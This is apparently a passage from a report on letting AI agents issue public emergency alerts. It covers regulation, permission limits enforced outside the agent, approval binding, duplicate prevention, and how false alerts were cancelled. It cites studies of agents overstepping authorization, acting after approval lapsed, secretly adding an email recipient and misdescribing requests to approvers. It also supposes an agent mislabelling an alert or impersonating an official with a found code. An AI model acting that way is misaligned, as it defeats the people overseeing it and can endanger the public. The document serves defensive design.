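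FEMA also requires each authority to send a practice message to FEMA's test system every month, and suspends live access if the authority misses three months in a row. The requirement applies to the authority, not each operator, so an agent could send the message every month while the staff forgot how. The practice message must have the status "Actual," because the test system's simulated feeds do not show messages marked "Test" or "Exercise." An agent mistakenly connected to the live system would therefore send the public a message that software treats as real, even though the text says it is a test.

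### What Congress ordered after Hawaii

After Hawaii's false missile alert, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that FEMA recommended but did not require that alert software let users preview or cancel an alert (DHS OIG, 2018). FEMA promised to write requirements for critical functions and training into its agreements with authorities (Hawaii Free Press), with a target date of October 31, 2019 (*FEMA Agrees to Make Vendors Change Emergency Alert Software*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2018). It is unclear how far FEMA has kept this promise. Its sign-up instructions still refer to recommended capabilities, and it "encourages" vendors to test their products, although its design guide requires them to.

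In December 2019, Congress gave FEMA a year to develop minimum requirements for the state, tribal and local governments that use IPAWS. The law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists what they must cover, including:

- whether a single person can start an alert;
- how officials confirm an emergency and start, change or cancel an alert;
- how to test software without accidentally alerting the public;
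- annual training and recertification;
- what to tell the public after a false alert.

Congress told FEMA to address the first item but did not specify how, so the item does not require a two-person rule. In FEMA's map of the sending process, the originator obtains approvals "if applicable," and an optional FEMA course teaches authorities how to define an approval process.

The law also made the federal government primarily responsible for missile alerts, with some room to delegate that authority to states. IPAWS may be unable to enforce this. The 2019 application form, which predates the law, has no code for missiles, and Hawaii's false missile alert went out as a Civil Danger Warning. Unless FEMA has since created a separate code, it cannot block a state's missile warnings without also blocking that state's warnings about other civil dangers.

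FEMA must also report each false alert to Congress within 15 days, including its cause, so an authority using an agent would need good enough records to work out quickly why the agent acted. Software developers must give FEMA a copy of each version before any authority uses it. A vendor can replace the AI model without changing the interface, and it is unclear whether that would count as a new version.

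FEMA has been slow to implement the law. In January 2026, more than five years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service reported only that FEMA had taken steps to develop the requirements, annual recertification and a certification program for software. *Software Certification Program* (Hagood, 2024) described the software program as still in development in December 2024, with goals that include restricting access to authorized personnel and reducing inaccurate alerts. If FEMA has not finished it, adding tests for agents now would be easier than changing the rules later.

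### What the FCC has required and proposed

The FCC's order of June 25, 2026 mainly addresses hijacking. It requires broadcasters and other EAS participants to use strong passwords, install security patches promptly and put their equipment behind firewalls, according to SC Media's *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables* (2026). The FCC also ended a broader 2022 proceeding in which it had proposed requiring participants to certify each year that they had a cybersecurity plan.

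The FCC has only proposed requiring the authentication of alerts, although SC Media presents it as another new requirement. Stations must already reject an alert with an invalid digital signature, but they may transmit one with no signature. The FCC (2026) proposes to close this gap for alerts in the CAP format. The change seems to require little work, because IPAWS already signs every alert it issues. In the 2023 nationwide test, only 23 of 20,682 participants reported a problem with the signature.

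Authentication is much harder for the older alerts that stations relay to one another as audio tones. An advisory group estimated in 2018 that a signature would add 8.6 seconds, and each station in the chain would probably add its own delay. Four stations would then add more than half a minute. Stations would also need internet access to keep their certificates current, and a disaster may cut off that access. The FCC has asked for comments on authenticating these alerts but has not proposed a specific rule.

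The FCC also proposes giving each phone alert one identifier that all carriers would use. Carriers currently assign their own, and one carrier uses different identifiers for each generation of its network, so a phone that switches networks can display the same alert twice. The FCC thinks this may have caused some of the duplicates during the 2025 Los Angeles fires. A common identifier would help phones recognize copies of an alert, but it would not stop an agent from writing a second alert about the same fire, because the second alert would have its own identifier.

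Authentication cannot stop a genuine sender's mistake, such as the false siren alert that Washington State's Emergency Management Division issued in November 2026. The division had urged the FCC to adopt end-to-end authentication to prevent "spoofing, tampering, or false alerts." The FCC notes that IPAWS is outside this proceeding because FEMA runs it. Any federal limit on which alerts an agent may originate would therefore have to come from FEMA or Congress.

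Comments closed on August 31, 2026, and replies on September 29. In its reply, APCO, an association of public safety communications professionals, urged the FCC to prioritize authentication and more precise targeting. *State Broadcasters Want the FCC to Ease Into Software-Based EAS* (Langan, 2026) reports that broadcasters' associations covering 49 states support another proposal, which would let software replace dedicated EAS equipment, as long as the change is voluntary. On October 22, the president signed the Mystic Alerts Act, which directs the FCC to write rules for delivering alerts by satellite. *FEMA conducts nationwide emergency alert test* (Skinner, 2026) reports that FEMA scheduled a nationwide EAS test for November 17 that excluded phones. As of early December, the FCC does not appear to have decided on authentication or the common identifier.

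### Would the EU treat an alerting agent as high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The Act does not require a person to approve each action, and a stop button is of little use once an alert is seconds away from people's phones.

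The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate. The rule does not apply to public alerts, but it resembles the Air Force's two-person rule because both people must be competent to judge. It adds the requirement that they verify the match separately.

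The Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention public warnings. The closest entry covers systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, dispatch emergency services, or set their priorities. An agent that reads transcripts of emergency calls to judge whether a fire is real would probably be high-risk, but one that turns gauge readings into flood warnings probably would not, even if it could alert a whole city. This is odd, because the flood agent could do more harm.

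There is also an exemption for systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks and pose no significant risk. A vendor could plausibly claim it for a tool that only transcribes calls, but not easily for an agent that decides which calls justify an alert.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, including emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

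A separate part of the Act may affect more alerting agents. Organizations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An alert that a manager has read and approved would probably not need the disclosure, but one that an agent wrote and sent without human review might.

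### NIST's work on agent identity

In a February 2026 concept paper, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) proposed a project to show how organizations could apply existing login and access standards to AI agents. The project would cover how to identify an agent, limit what it can reach, record whose authority it is using, and trace its actions. NIST also launched a wider initiative on agent standards that month.

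The concept paper consists mostly of questions and imposes no requirements. One question is how to give an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. This is easier for alerting than for most office work, because an alert has few fields and an authority can send all its alerts through one program.

### Designing an agent's permission

No federal rule covers agents, so an authority would have to write its own. The numbers below are for an imaginary river county with 50,000 residents.

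| Limit | Example for alerts the agent may send without approval |
|---|---|
| Hazard type | River flooding only |
| Area | Flood zones that staff have drawn in advance |
| Audience size | At most 800 people per alert |
| Template | Approved wording, with the place and time chosen from lists |
| Hours | Only when no approver can be reached |
| Rate | At most two alerts in any 12 hours |
| Expiry | The alert lapses after two hours, and the permission after 90 days |
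| Credentials | The agent can save drafts, but a separate program sends them |

The limits on audience and rate depend on each other. An agent that may alert 800 people at a time could still reach 40,000 by sending 50 alerts to different streets. If it may send at most two alerts in any 12-hour period, it can wrongly alert no more than 1,600 people in that period. The limit must apply to every 12-hour period, because if the count reset at noon, the agent could send two alerts at 11:59 and two more at 12:01. An update that enlarges the area should count toward the limit, but a cancellation should not, since the agent may need to withdraw its own mistake.

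Approved message templates can limit an agent to flood alerts, which IPAWS cannot do with event codes. FEMA's application form has no code for floods, so a county would probably have to send a flood message under a catch-all code such as "Local Area Emergency." Templates also limit what an attacker can achieve with planted instructions, because the agent can only choose among messages that staff have already accepted. A good starting point for writing them would be FEMA's free Message Design Dashboard, which drafts phone alerts from details that the user enters, using vetted content for more than 50 hazards. However, a fixed text can't include new information, such as the collapse of a bridge on the usual escape route.

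An agent's permission to send alerts without approval should depend on whether an approver is available, not on the time of day. Kerr County suggests that the agent should not be kept quiet at night, because that is when it is most likely to find nobody available to approve an alert. While an approver is available, the agent asks for approval. If nobody answers within a set time, it may send the few alerts on its list.

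The agent's permission to send alerts should expire so that somebody has to review it, ideally before each flood season. It should also end whenever the vendor changes the model, because the tests that justified it may no longer apply.

An authority could also ask FEMA for a second IPAWS identity for the agent, with its own certificate and fewer event codes. The toolkit encourages authorities to organize their access around their own needs, though it is unclear whether FEMA would approve a separate identity for an agent. If that identity did not include the evacuation code, IPAWS would reject any alert the agent sent with that code, even if the county's own software failed to block it. FEMA could also identify the agent's alerts and revoke its certificate without cutting off the staff. A second identity would do little to limit the area the agent could alert, because FEMA usually grants permissions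 by county.

### Why the agent should not enforce its own limits

A county can enforce these limits more reliably in ordinary code than in the agent's instructions. Instructions are easy to write, but agents exceeded their authorization in about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' test runs. An alarming report may lead a language model to conclude that a limit doesn't apply, but it can't change the result when code compares an audience of 4,200 with a limit of 800.

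The agent should therefore submit its drafts to a separate program, which holds the certificate and works as follows:

1. It reads the event code, text and polygon from the draft itself and ignores the agent's description of them.
2. It calculates the audience from its own map and population data.
3. It compares each value with the permission and treats anything the permission does not expressly allow as forbidden.
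4. It sends the alert, passes it to a person for approval, or rejects it and tells both the agent and the staff why.

The agent must not be able to read the certificate or edit the rules, the map or the population data. Widening the permission should take two people, but anyone on duty should be able to suspend it. An approval for one alert must not become a permission to send others like it. (Single-use approvals come up under "Making sure that what is sent is what was approved.")

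The program also has to control every channel through which the agent can reach the public. IPAWS permissions do not cover sign-up services such as CodeRED, sirens such as Washington's, or the county's social media accounts. An agent with access to any of these could cause a panic without using IPAWS.

An agent could get around the limits with a phone call. FEMA (2023) describes a policy for sending, updating or canceling alerts on another authority's behalf. Under this policy, the state's contact person proves their identity with a code that consists of the state's abbreviation and five digits and changes every quarter. An agent that found the code in an old email and could make phone calls might pass as that person, so nothing the agent can read should contain the code.

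### One county's alert classes

The same county might divide its alerts like this. An authority would have to set the figures from its own population, hazards and staffing.

| Alert class | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Practice message | Send it with a test certificate | No approval needed |
| "Move to higher ground," up to 800 people | Send it if the gauge is at flood stage and nobody answers within two minutes | The duty manager, if reachable |
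| "Stay indoors" because of smoke | Draft it | One trained person |
| Evacuation of up to 5,000 people | Draft it | One trained person who has checked the source |
| Any alert to more than 5,000 people | Draft it | Two trained people |
| Child abduction | Pass the report to the state | The state |
| Missile attack | Nothing, and it has no template | Primarily the federal government |

Suppose the river reaches flood stage at 2 a.m. The agent chooses the higher-ground template and a zone where 600 people live. The program checks the reading against the gauge's own feed, counts the residents and finds no other alerts in the past 12 hours. It calls the duty manager, gets no answer for two minutes, and sends the message. It keeps calling, because somebody still has to decide whether the town needs to evacuate.

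On another night, the agent drafts the evacuation warning for 4,200 people around the northern school on Mill Road. The program sends the draft to the duty manager because the agent may not order evacuations. If the agent labeled the warning as a higher-ground message to avoid the delay, the program would reject it because the text would not match the template. If a software fault like the one in Los Angeles removed the polygon before this check, the program would count 50,000 people and require a second approver.

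None of these checks would reveal that the callers meant the southern school. That still depends on the manager.

### What rules fixed in advance cannot do

A permission limits the harm of a false alert but can't establish whether the alert is true. If a branch jams a river gauge at flood stage, the agent can wake 800 people with a false flood alert without breaking any rules. Checking the reading against a second gauge would help more than a stricter permission.

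Rules also don't cover hazards that nobody planned for. A dam might crack upstream while the gauge in town still shows a normal level, and the agent would have no permission to warn anyone. Kerr County's missing upstream gauge would have caused a similar problem. Staff therefore need a quick way to send alerts that the agent isn't permitted to send. If they use it every month, the rules are probably too narrow.

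The population figures behind the limits can also be wrong. They usually count residents, but a riverside zone with 600 residents might hold 2,000 people during a festival. The program would then underestimate a false alert's reach or, if somebody had updated the count, block a real warning for reaching too many people. For life-saving messages with simple instructions, it may be better to limit only the area and have a high number of people trigger a review instead of blocking the alert.

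Some local authorities have no alerting permission that could be narrowed for an agent. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 federal audit, which found that local authorities with access to IPAWS covered 70% of the US population. Elsewhere, local officials may have to ask the state to send an alert. An agent in the state's office would inherit permission to alert the whole state, so the state's own software would have to keep the agent from alerting the wrong county.

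Officials will be tempted to widen the limits after a missed alert and tighten them after a false one. Before changing a limit, an authority could test the new one on several years of past incidents and count the real alerts it would have blocked and the false ones it would have allowed. The authority should also keep every rejected draft and check later whether the hazard was real.

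## Making sure that what is sent is what was approved

Even if two managers approve a sound fire evacuation warning, the public can receive a different one, because the warning then passes through software that may alter it. The fire may also move before anyone sends the warning. Binding is a technical guarantee that an authority sends exactly what its managers approved.

### Three gaps between approval and sending

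Suppose the duty manager approves an evacuation warning for the streets around the northern school on Mill Road. The warning may change before it goes out. The agent might add a sentence of its own advice, or a fault might remove the polygon, as happened in Los Angeles.

The facts may also change after approval. If a fire crew reports a minute later that the southern school is burning, the text and polygon still match what the manager approved, but the warning now covers the wrong streets.

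Finally, the software may use one approval twice. If the connection to IPAWS drops before a reply arrives, an agent may conclude that the alert failed and send it again.

An employee who checks an alert and then presses send avoids most of these gaps, because one person sees the message, holds the login and remembers whether it has gone out. Using an agent separates these roles. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in software development, where an agent may hold the credential for publishing a code change while a person reviews the change in another program. The agent can then publish the change without approval.

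The proposed remedy is to give the credential only to a small trusted component, like the separate sending program from the previous section. Before acting, the component checks for an approval record that matches the exact content, the version of the rules in force and the steps the workflow actually took. A log entry reading "Alice approved" is not enough, because it doesn't show what she approved. If a reviewer edits a draft, the record covers the edited version, and any later change invalidates it.

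Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by reconstructing approval records from 271,035 past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. This showed that the design is feasible, but not that it prevents errors in live use. The design allows only one approver per decision, so an authority that wants two would have to extend it.

### Checking authority at the moment of sending

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover that exact action. An approval that was valid a minute earlier does not count if it has since lapsed. A justification has five parts:

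| Condition | What it requires | For the Mill Road warning |
|---|---|---|
| A live grant | An approval that covers this exact action and that nobody has withdrawn | The manager still approves |
| Current premises | The facts behind the approval have not changed | The crew still places the fire at the northern school |
| Ready dependencies | Everything that must happen first has happened | Police have opened the escape route that the message names |
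| An exact match | The request is identical to what the approver allowed | Same text, polygon, codes and expiry time |
| An eligible path | Nobody has canceled or replaced this line of work | The incident is open, and no newer draft has replaced this one |

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose one manager approves the warning based on a crew report from 2:10 a.m. A new report arrives at 2:15, and a second manager reads it, approves the warning, then withdraws that approval. Software that checks separately for a standing approval and for current evidence would accept the first manager's approval together with the 2:15 report, even though nobody who has read that report still approves the warning.

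The check and the action must also happen as one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro compared several designs in 300 runs in which one service held the approvals and another made the changes. Rechecking the approval shortly before the action stopped actions whose approval was already gone, but not those whose approval disappeared between the check and the action. The only design that stopped both used a reservation, which is a short-lived, single-use permit for one exact action.

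A reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it has ended, so an alerting authority should limit reservations to a few seconds. An authority can avoid the problem by using the same program to send alerts and handle withdrawals. A manager who presses "withdraw" would then learn whether the alert has been stopped or has already gone out. Software still cannot rule out the fire moving in the second after the check.

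### What goes wrong without that check

Santos-Grueiro reviewed 17 published security advisories about approval failures that have since been fixed in three agent products: Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval did not cover, such as running a command with arguments it had not displayed, even though nothing had changed since the approval. In the other five, something changed after the approval, but the product still treated the approval as valid. For example, a user approved a script and the product ran a rewritten version.

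Looking only for changes made after approval would therefore have missed most of these failures. The advisories can't show how common such failures are, because they include only problems that somebody found and reported, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

The five-model study tested whether agents notice when they lose authority. Each agent worked through 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, and was told to make the change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the approval's owner withdrew it or one of the conditions changed. The agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to look up the current status. The table shows how often agents finished the task with an unauthorized change.

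| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter refused some of the requests.)

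The results in the first column are partly due to the test's design, because an agent with no signal could not see some of the changes. But the agents' ordinary reading tools could have revealed 14 of the 36 changes, and GPT-5.6 Sol still made an unauthorized change in eight of those cases and Sonnet in nine. The status tool helped GPT because GPT used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. An alerting authority should therefore notify its agent automatically whenever an approval lapses, rather than rely on the agent to check.

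An approval can lapse after the agent has taken its last step, so a notice is not enough. Santos-Grueiro tested LangChain, a popular framework for building agents, on cases where the facts changed while an action awaited approval. LangChain carried out all 28 affected actions without rechecking, and the model had no chance to intervene. With the new check in place, it carried out none of them.

That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the check and the scoring applied the same rule. Computer-checked proofs show that the rule holds within a formal model, but they assume three conditions that an authority has to ensure itself: every action passes through the check, the sources of evidence are trustworthy, and the rule lists every relevant fact.

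Tying an approval to too many facts is also a mistake. When Santos-Grueiro let any change in a service's records invalidate an approval, the check refused all nine harmless cases in one test. It allowed all nine when approvals depended only on facts that mattered for the action. A fire's incident log may change every few seconds as calls come in, so an approval tied to the whole log might never remain valid long enough to be used. The approval should depend on a few entries, such as the crew's confirmed location.

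### An approval screen the agent cannot write

An exact match between the approved alert and the sent alert protects the public only if the managers saw what they were approving. If the agent writes the description on the approval screen, the managers may read a plausible description and unknowingly approve a different alert.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this problem to online payments. European rules require a payment code to be tied to the amount and payee that the customer sees, so that a thief cannot spend the code on another transaction. Their design applies the same idea to agents:

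1. The agent sends its request to a gateway on a separate machine, which it cannot alter.
2. The gateway puts the request into a standard form, stores it and computes a fingerprint, a short string that changes if any part of the request changes.
3. The gateway builds the approval screen from the stored request. This is trusted rendering. The agent may add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
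4. The user's phone signs the fingerprint.
5. The gateway carries out the stored request and ignores any new version from the agent. This is effect binding.

In one test, a user asked an agent to send a report to their boss, and the agent secretly added a blind copy to another address. All 15 language models that acted as approvers accepted the email when they saw the agent's own description of it, but refused when they saw the gateway's version, which listed both recipients.

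Across 23 such attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted screen. They refused no harmless requests when they saw the description, but refused 16% when they saw the trusted screen. Most of those refusals occurred because the test used placeholder text for an email's body and the models objected to it. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

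A simulated human approver who compared the whole screen with the task let through 3% of attacks in which the agent lied about its request when the screen was trusted, and 54% when the agent wrote the screen. The trusted screen made no difference for a simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it appeared. When the researchers also removed the explanation, that approver let through only 5%. The study included no real people, so it can't show which kind of approver an emergency manager would resemble.

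The approval screen proposed earlier for Mill Road includes a statement of uncertainty. This line cannot come from the stored alert, because only the agent can report that it guessed which school the callers meant. The screen should mark the line as the agent's statement.

Kodathala and colleagues treat it as a flaw if two different requests can produce the same screen. Maps can have this flaw, because a small stray polygon on the far side of the county could easily fall outside the visible area. The screen should state how many shapes the alert contains, and the map should zoom out until all of them fit.

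The phone added no measurable protection compared with a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. However, none of the experiments tampered with that computer's display, so they did not test the main benefit of a separate device. An agent that kept asking still got a harmful action past a simulated approver in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on how often it could ask.

An authority should not assume that its vendor's software ensures that the alert sent is the one approved. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten frameworks and protocols for building agents, and could test eight approval mechanisms for whether an action could change after approval. Three resisted such changes, one resisted them unless someone could edit its stored data, and four allowed them.

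### One approval, one alert

Duplicate alerts can still go out when each approval is valid for a single use. Suppose the software sends an evacuation warning and the reply from IPAWS gets lost. The agent asks to send the warning again, and the approval system issues a new single-use permit because the manager did approve this warning. The public then gets two alerts, even though each permit was used only once.

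In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents request the same action again when the outcome of the first request is uncertain. They tested three families of models on 282 high-risk actions, such as payments. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% when the confirmation got lost, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result, and 24% when another agent took over or the system restarted.

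Their system, CapLease, keeps a lasting record of the decision and does not rely on the permit. It works in three stages:

1. **Issue.** The software creates one record for this action and this confirmation, with the number of uses allowed. A repeated request leads back to the same record.
2. **Prepare.** Just before acting, the software marks the record as in progress and gives it a fixed key. If two processes try at once, only one succeeds.
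3. **Commit.** Once the receiver confirms the action, the software marks the record as used. If no reply arrives, it tries again with the same key, and the receiver returns the earlier result without acting twice.

Xu and colleagues killed and restarted CapLease at different points in 12,000 tests and found no duplicate actions. An ordinary server that kept the same records did equally well, so an authority could get this benefit without adopting CapLease.

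The guarantee holds only if the receiver recognizes repeated messages. When Xu and colleagues used a receiver that did not, duplicates reappeared. An alert's identifier could serve as the key, but an authority should use FEMA's test system to find out whether IPAWS ignores a second message with the same identifier. If IPAWS does not ignore it, the software should check whether the alert is already active before resending it. Los Angeles County made a similar check in 2025, using an alert tracker run by PBS.

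CapLease also relies on correct descriptions of each tool. When the researchers falsely labeled tools with real effects as read-only, 97% of the test cases ended in an unsafe action. It must recognize when two differently written requests mean the same thing, and rules written for each tool reduced the share of repeats that were missed from 13.9% to 0.9%. If alerts must exactly match what was approved, an agent that rewords "Leave now" as "Evacuate immediately" would need a new approval, and the manager should see that a similar alert has already gone out.

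Sometimes an authority wants to repeat a warning, for example to reach people who slept through it. CapLease allows the manager to approve two uses from the start.

None of this prevents duplicates that arise in the phone network. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the repeated alerts in Los Angeles to network overload, long alert durations and a lack of unique message identifiers. It rejects the early theory about cell towers that had lost power. The FCC's proposed common identifier would address only the lack of unique identifiers.

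### When instructions change partway

As fires move and managers revise their instructions, software that keeps every earlier decision may act on an approval that no longer applies. Discarding all earlier decisions after each revision avoids this but wastes time.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records which decisions depend on which facts. In the paper's example, an agent is booking flights for two passengers. When one passenger's date changes, the software cancels that passenger's flight choice and anything based on it, but keeps the other passenger's approvals. If the new fare is $120 and the user set a limit of $100, it prompts the user only about the limit. The software can allow an action, request whatever is missing, or block an action that breaks a rule the user cannot waive.

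The researchers tested the system with three models on 164 airline and retail tasks. When the agents had only written rules to follow, 75 of the 492 runs included an unsafe action. Three existing safeguards reduced that to between 41 and 45, and the new system reduced it to eight. The agents completed at least as many tasks as before in five of the six combinations of model and task type, so most of the reduction did not come from refusing work.

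A separate test used constructed cases to compare ways of handling a change when the user would answer at most four questions. Reusing old approvals completed 25% of cases safely. Starting over was never unsafe, but it also completed just 25% because it reached the question limit. The new system completed 91.7%. An emergency manager working at night would also have limited patience for questions, but these cases followed fixed rules and involved no real users.

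The main tests also used simulated users, and ran each task only once. Developers must list dependencies by hand, and an outdated approval would stay in force if they missed one. The final check is separate from the action, so a change made between the two could go undetected unless the receiving service prevents it.

In the Mill Road example, suppose the crew confirms the northern school but reports that only the streets east of it are in danger. The confirmed location stays the same, but the polygon, the audience size and any street names in the text have to change. Because an alert is short, the managers should approve the whole new version, but the software can highlight the changes and skip questions they have already answered.

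### One alert from draft to IPAWS

These methods can work together. Suppose the fire at the northern school grows, and the agent drafts an evacuation warning for 6,300 people. The imaginary county from the previous section requires two trained people for any alert to more than 5,000. The fingerprints below are shortened and invented.

1. **2:20:00.** The agent proposes the text and polygon. The sending service, which alone holds the county's IPAWS certificate, puts them in a standard form, stores them and counts the residents.
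2. **2:20:01.** The service computes a fingerprint of the text and polygon, 7c41. It includes the event code, place codes, status, channels, expiry time and identifier, so that nobody can change those either. It leaves out the time sent, which nobody knows yet.
3. **2:20:02.** The service notes what the alert depends on, which is the crew's location report, entry 12 in the incident log.
4. **2:20:05.** Two managers each get a screen that the service has built from the stored draft. Each marks the fire's location on a blank map before seeing the agent's polygon.
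5. **2:22:10.** Both have approved. Their phones have signed 7c41, with an expiry time ten minutes away.
6. **2:22:11.** The service marks the approvals as in progress, so that no other process can use them. It builds the outgoing message, reads the text, polygon and other fields back out of it, and computes the fingerprint again. The result is 7c41.
7. **2:22:11.** The service checks that entry 12 still stands and that neither manager has withdrawn. It then signs the message and sends it to IPAWS.
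8. **2:22:12.** IPAWS accepts the message, and the service marks the approvals as used.

The managers take up nearly all of the two minutes. In the researchers' tests, Santos-Grueiro's check added less than a millisecond on average, CapLease's three stages took about one millisecond, and the gateway took three or four milliseconds for each of its main steps. Even an automatic earthquake alert would have time for an exact match and a guard against duplicates.

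If the crew corrects the location at 2:21, the service blocks the alert at step 7, and the agent has to prepare a new draft with a new fingerprint. An incident log that stops responding is a harder problem. Santos-Grueiro's rule blocks any action when required evidence is missing, which is sensible for a software update but could be deadly in a fire. The county should decide beforehand how to handle such a failure. It might let the two managers send the alert if either has spoken to the crew in the past few minutes.

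### The same alert without its polygon

If the polygon disappears and only the county's place code is left, the warning would go to all 50,000 residents. The step at which the sequence stops the warning depends on when the polygon goes missing.

| When the polygon disappears | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the draft reaches the service | The fingerprints match, because the managers are reviewing the faulty version. The service refuses the draft at step 1 if the county requires a polygon in every evacuation warning. Otherwise, the managers have to notice "50,000 people" on the screen. |
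| After approval but before signing | At step 6, the service gets 19be instead of 7c41 and refuses to send the alert. |
| After signing | The signature no longer fits the message, so IPAWS should reject it. |
| In the phone network | Nothing at the county can stop it. |

The failure in Los Angeles seems closest to an alert losing its polygon between approval and signing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the polygon vanished after staff had configured the alert. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia reports that Genasys suspects a network disruption was the cause.

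Step 6 works only if the service computes the second fingerprint from the polygon in the outgoing message. If it used the stored draft instead, it would get 7c41 again, even though the message went out without a polygon.

If a message's fingerprint doesn't match the approved one, the service refuses to send it, and users can't override the refusal as they can the county-wide warning that Genasys added after that alert. The refusal doesn't have to delay the alert much, because the stored draft still has its polygon, so the service can rebuild the message and try again under the same approvals. If that also fails, the service should call the staff, who can ask the state to send the alert.

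### What binding cannot do

Two alerts can each match their approvals and still conflict. One might send residents north of a river across a bridge to a shelter, while the other sends residents south of the river across the same bridge the other way. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey (2026) built pairs of actions that were each allowed but broke a rule together. Nine language models almost always approved the actions when they saw them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they saw both. Hossain and colleagues likewise argue that an approval screen should show the projected combined effect of an action and the steps before it. An approver should therefore see every active alert on the same map as the new one.

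Binding also preserves the approvers' mistakes. If both managers wrongly believe that the callers meant the northern school, and no crew has arrived to correct them, the approvals are still valid, the evidence is unchanged and the fingerprints match. The service then sends the approved warning to the wrong streets.

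## Cancelling and correcting an alert

If the county sends an evacuation warning to the wrong streets around Mill Road, it can cancel the warning to stop further delivery and send a correction to tell people that the first message was wrong. Neither undoes what people did before staff noticed the mistake. Some families will already be in their cars, perhaps driving toward the school where the fire actually is.

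### How little a cancellation stops

Most phones get an alert before anyone could plausibly cancel it. When the FCC tested phone alerts with 37 partners, the median time to receive one was less than two minutes. Los Angeles County canceled its county-wide warning in 2 minutes and 47 seconds, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia. Even at that speed, more than half of the phones had probably received the warning already.

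A cancellation can still stop the repeats. According to the 2021 letters to the FCC, AT&T repeated alerts every 60 seconds, Verizon repeated them once after a minute, and T-Mobile repeated a test message six times, five minutes apart, on most of its networks. If the carriers still worked this way in January 2025, the cancellation came too late to stop Verizon's repeat and two of AT&T's, but in time to stop all of T-Mobile's. Repeats mainly help people who have just entered the area or switched on a phone. The FCC now wants carriers to keep delivering alerts to these people until the emergency ends, which would make a cancellation more useful after a false alert but more dangerous during a real emergency.

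Canceling an alert also generates no "all clear" and does not recall messages already on people's screens, according to Maui Now's *FCC Report* (2018), which reproduces the FCC's timeline for Hawaii. Hawaii canceled its missile alert after five minutes, but the public received nothing through the alert systems for another 33 minutes. Hara recommended adding a "recall" option to the state's software, though this could not undo the alert for people who had already read it.

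### Where the minutes went

The table counts minutes from the false alert.

| Step | Hawaii, 2018 | Ontario, 2020 | Los Angeles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff know of the mistake | 1 | 2 or less | Under 3 |
| Cancellation | 5 | None, and the alert expired | Under 3 |
| First public denial | 13, on social media | 31 or earlier, on the Weather Network | Before the correction, on social media |
| Work on the correction's text | Begins at 24 | Draft ready at 47 | Unknown |
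| Correction sent as an alert | 38 | 108 | 20 to 23 |

In Hawaii, the first meeting about a corrective alert came 19 minutes after the original alert sounded on the sender's phone. Before then, staff notified the governor, Pacific Command and the police, then called county agencies and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed their lines. The agency denied the threat on social media at 8:20. The governor passed this on four minutes later, delayed because he did not know his Twitter password.

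Choosing an event code took another four minutes. Staff needed two attempts to reach FEMA, then 45 seconds to agree with its employee that "Civil Emergency Message" would do. Logging in, writing the correction and sending it took the last 14 minutes. In Hara's slightly different account, staff created an event code that the system lacked. Perhaps they chose an existing federal code and had to add it to their own software. Hara also found that the missile plan had no protocol for announcing that a missile had been intercepted or landed harmlessly, so Hawaii would have struggled to send an all-clear after a real launch too.

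Ontario's delay came mostly from indecision. A supervisor told the officer who had sent the alert to follow the cancellation procedure, but the other duty officer didn't know what the procedure was. At 7:39, the center emailed emergency staff that a "retraction process" had begun, but the Government of Ontario could find no such process. An existing "End Alert" procedure expressly covered alerts sent in error and required a message to the public in the same form as the original, but nobody cited it all morning. Staff talked about retracting, ending, cancelling and pulling down the alert without agreeing on what any of these meant.

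Staff at Pelmorex, which runs the central system, made things worse by saying that the alert had expired and needed no further action. They also repeatedly advised against a second alert, which they thought would undermine public trust. Supervisors spent nearly half an hour texting about whether to send a quieter, "non-intrusive" alert. At 8:33, Pelmorex explained that such an alert would not reach televisions, radios or phones directly. Meanwhile, senior officials had heard about a brief, unrelated power loss at the Pickering plant, which left them unsure whether something had happened there after all.

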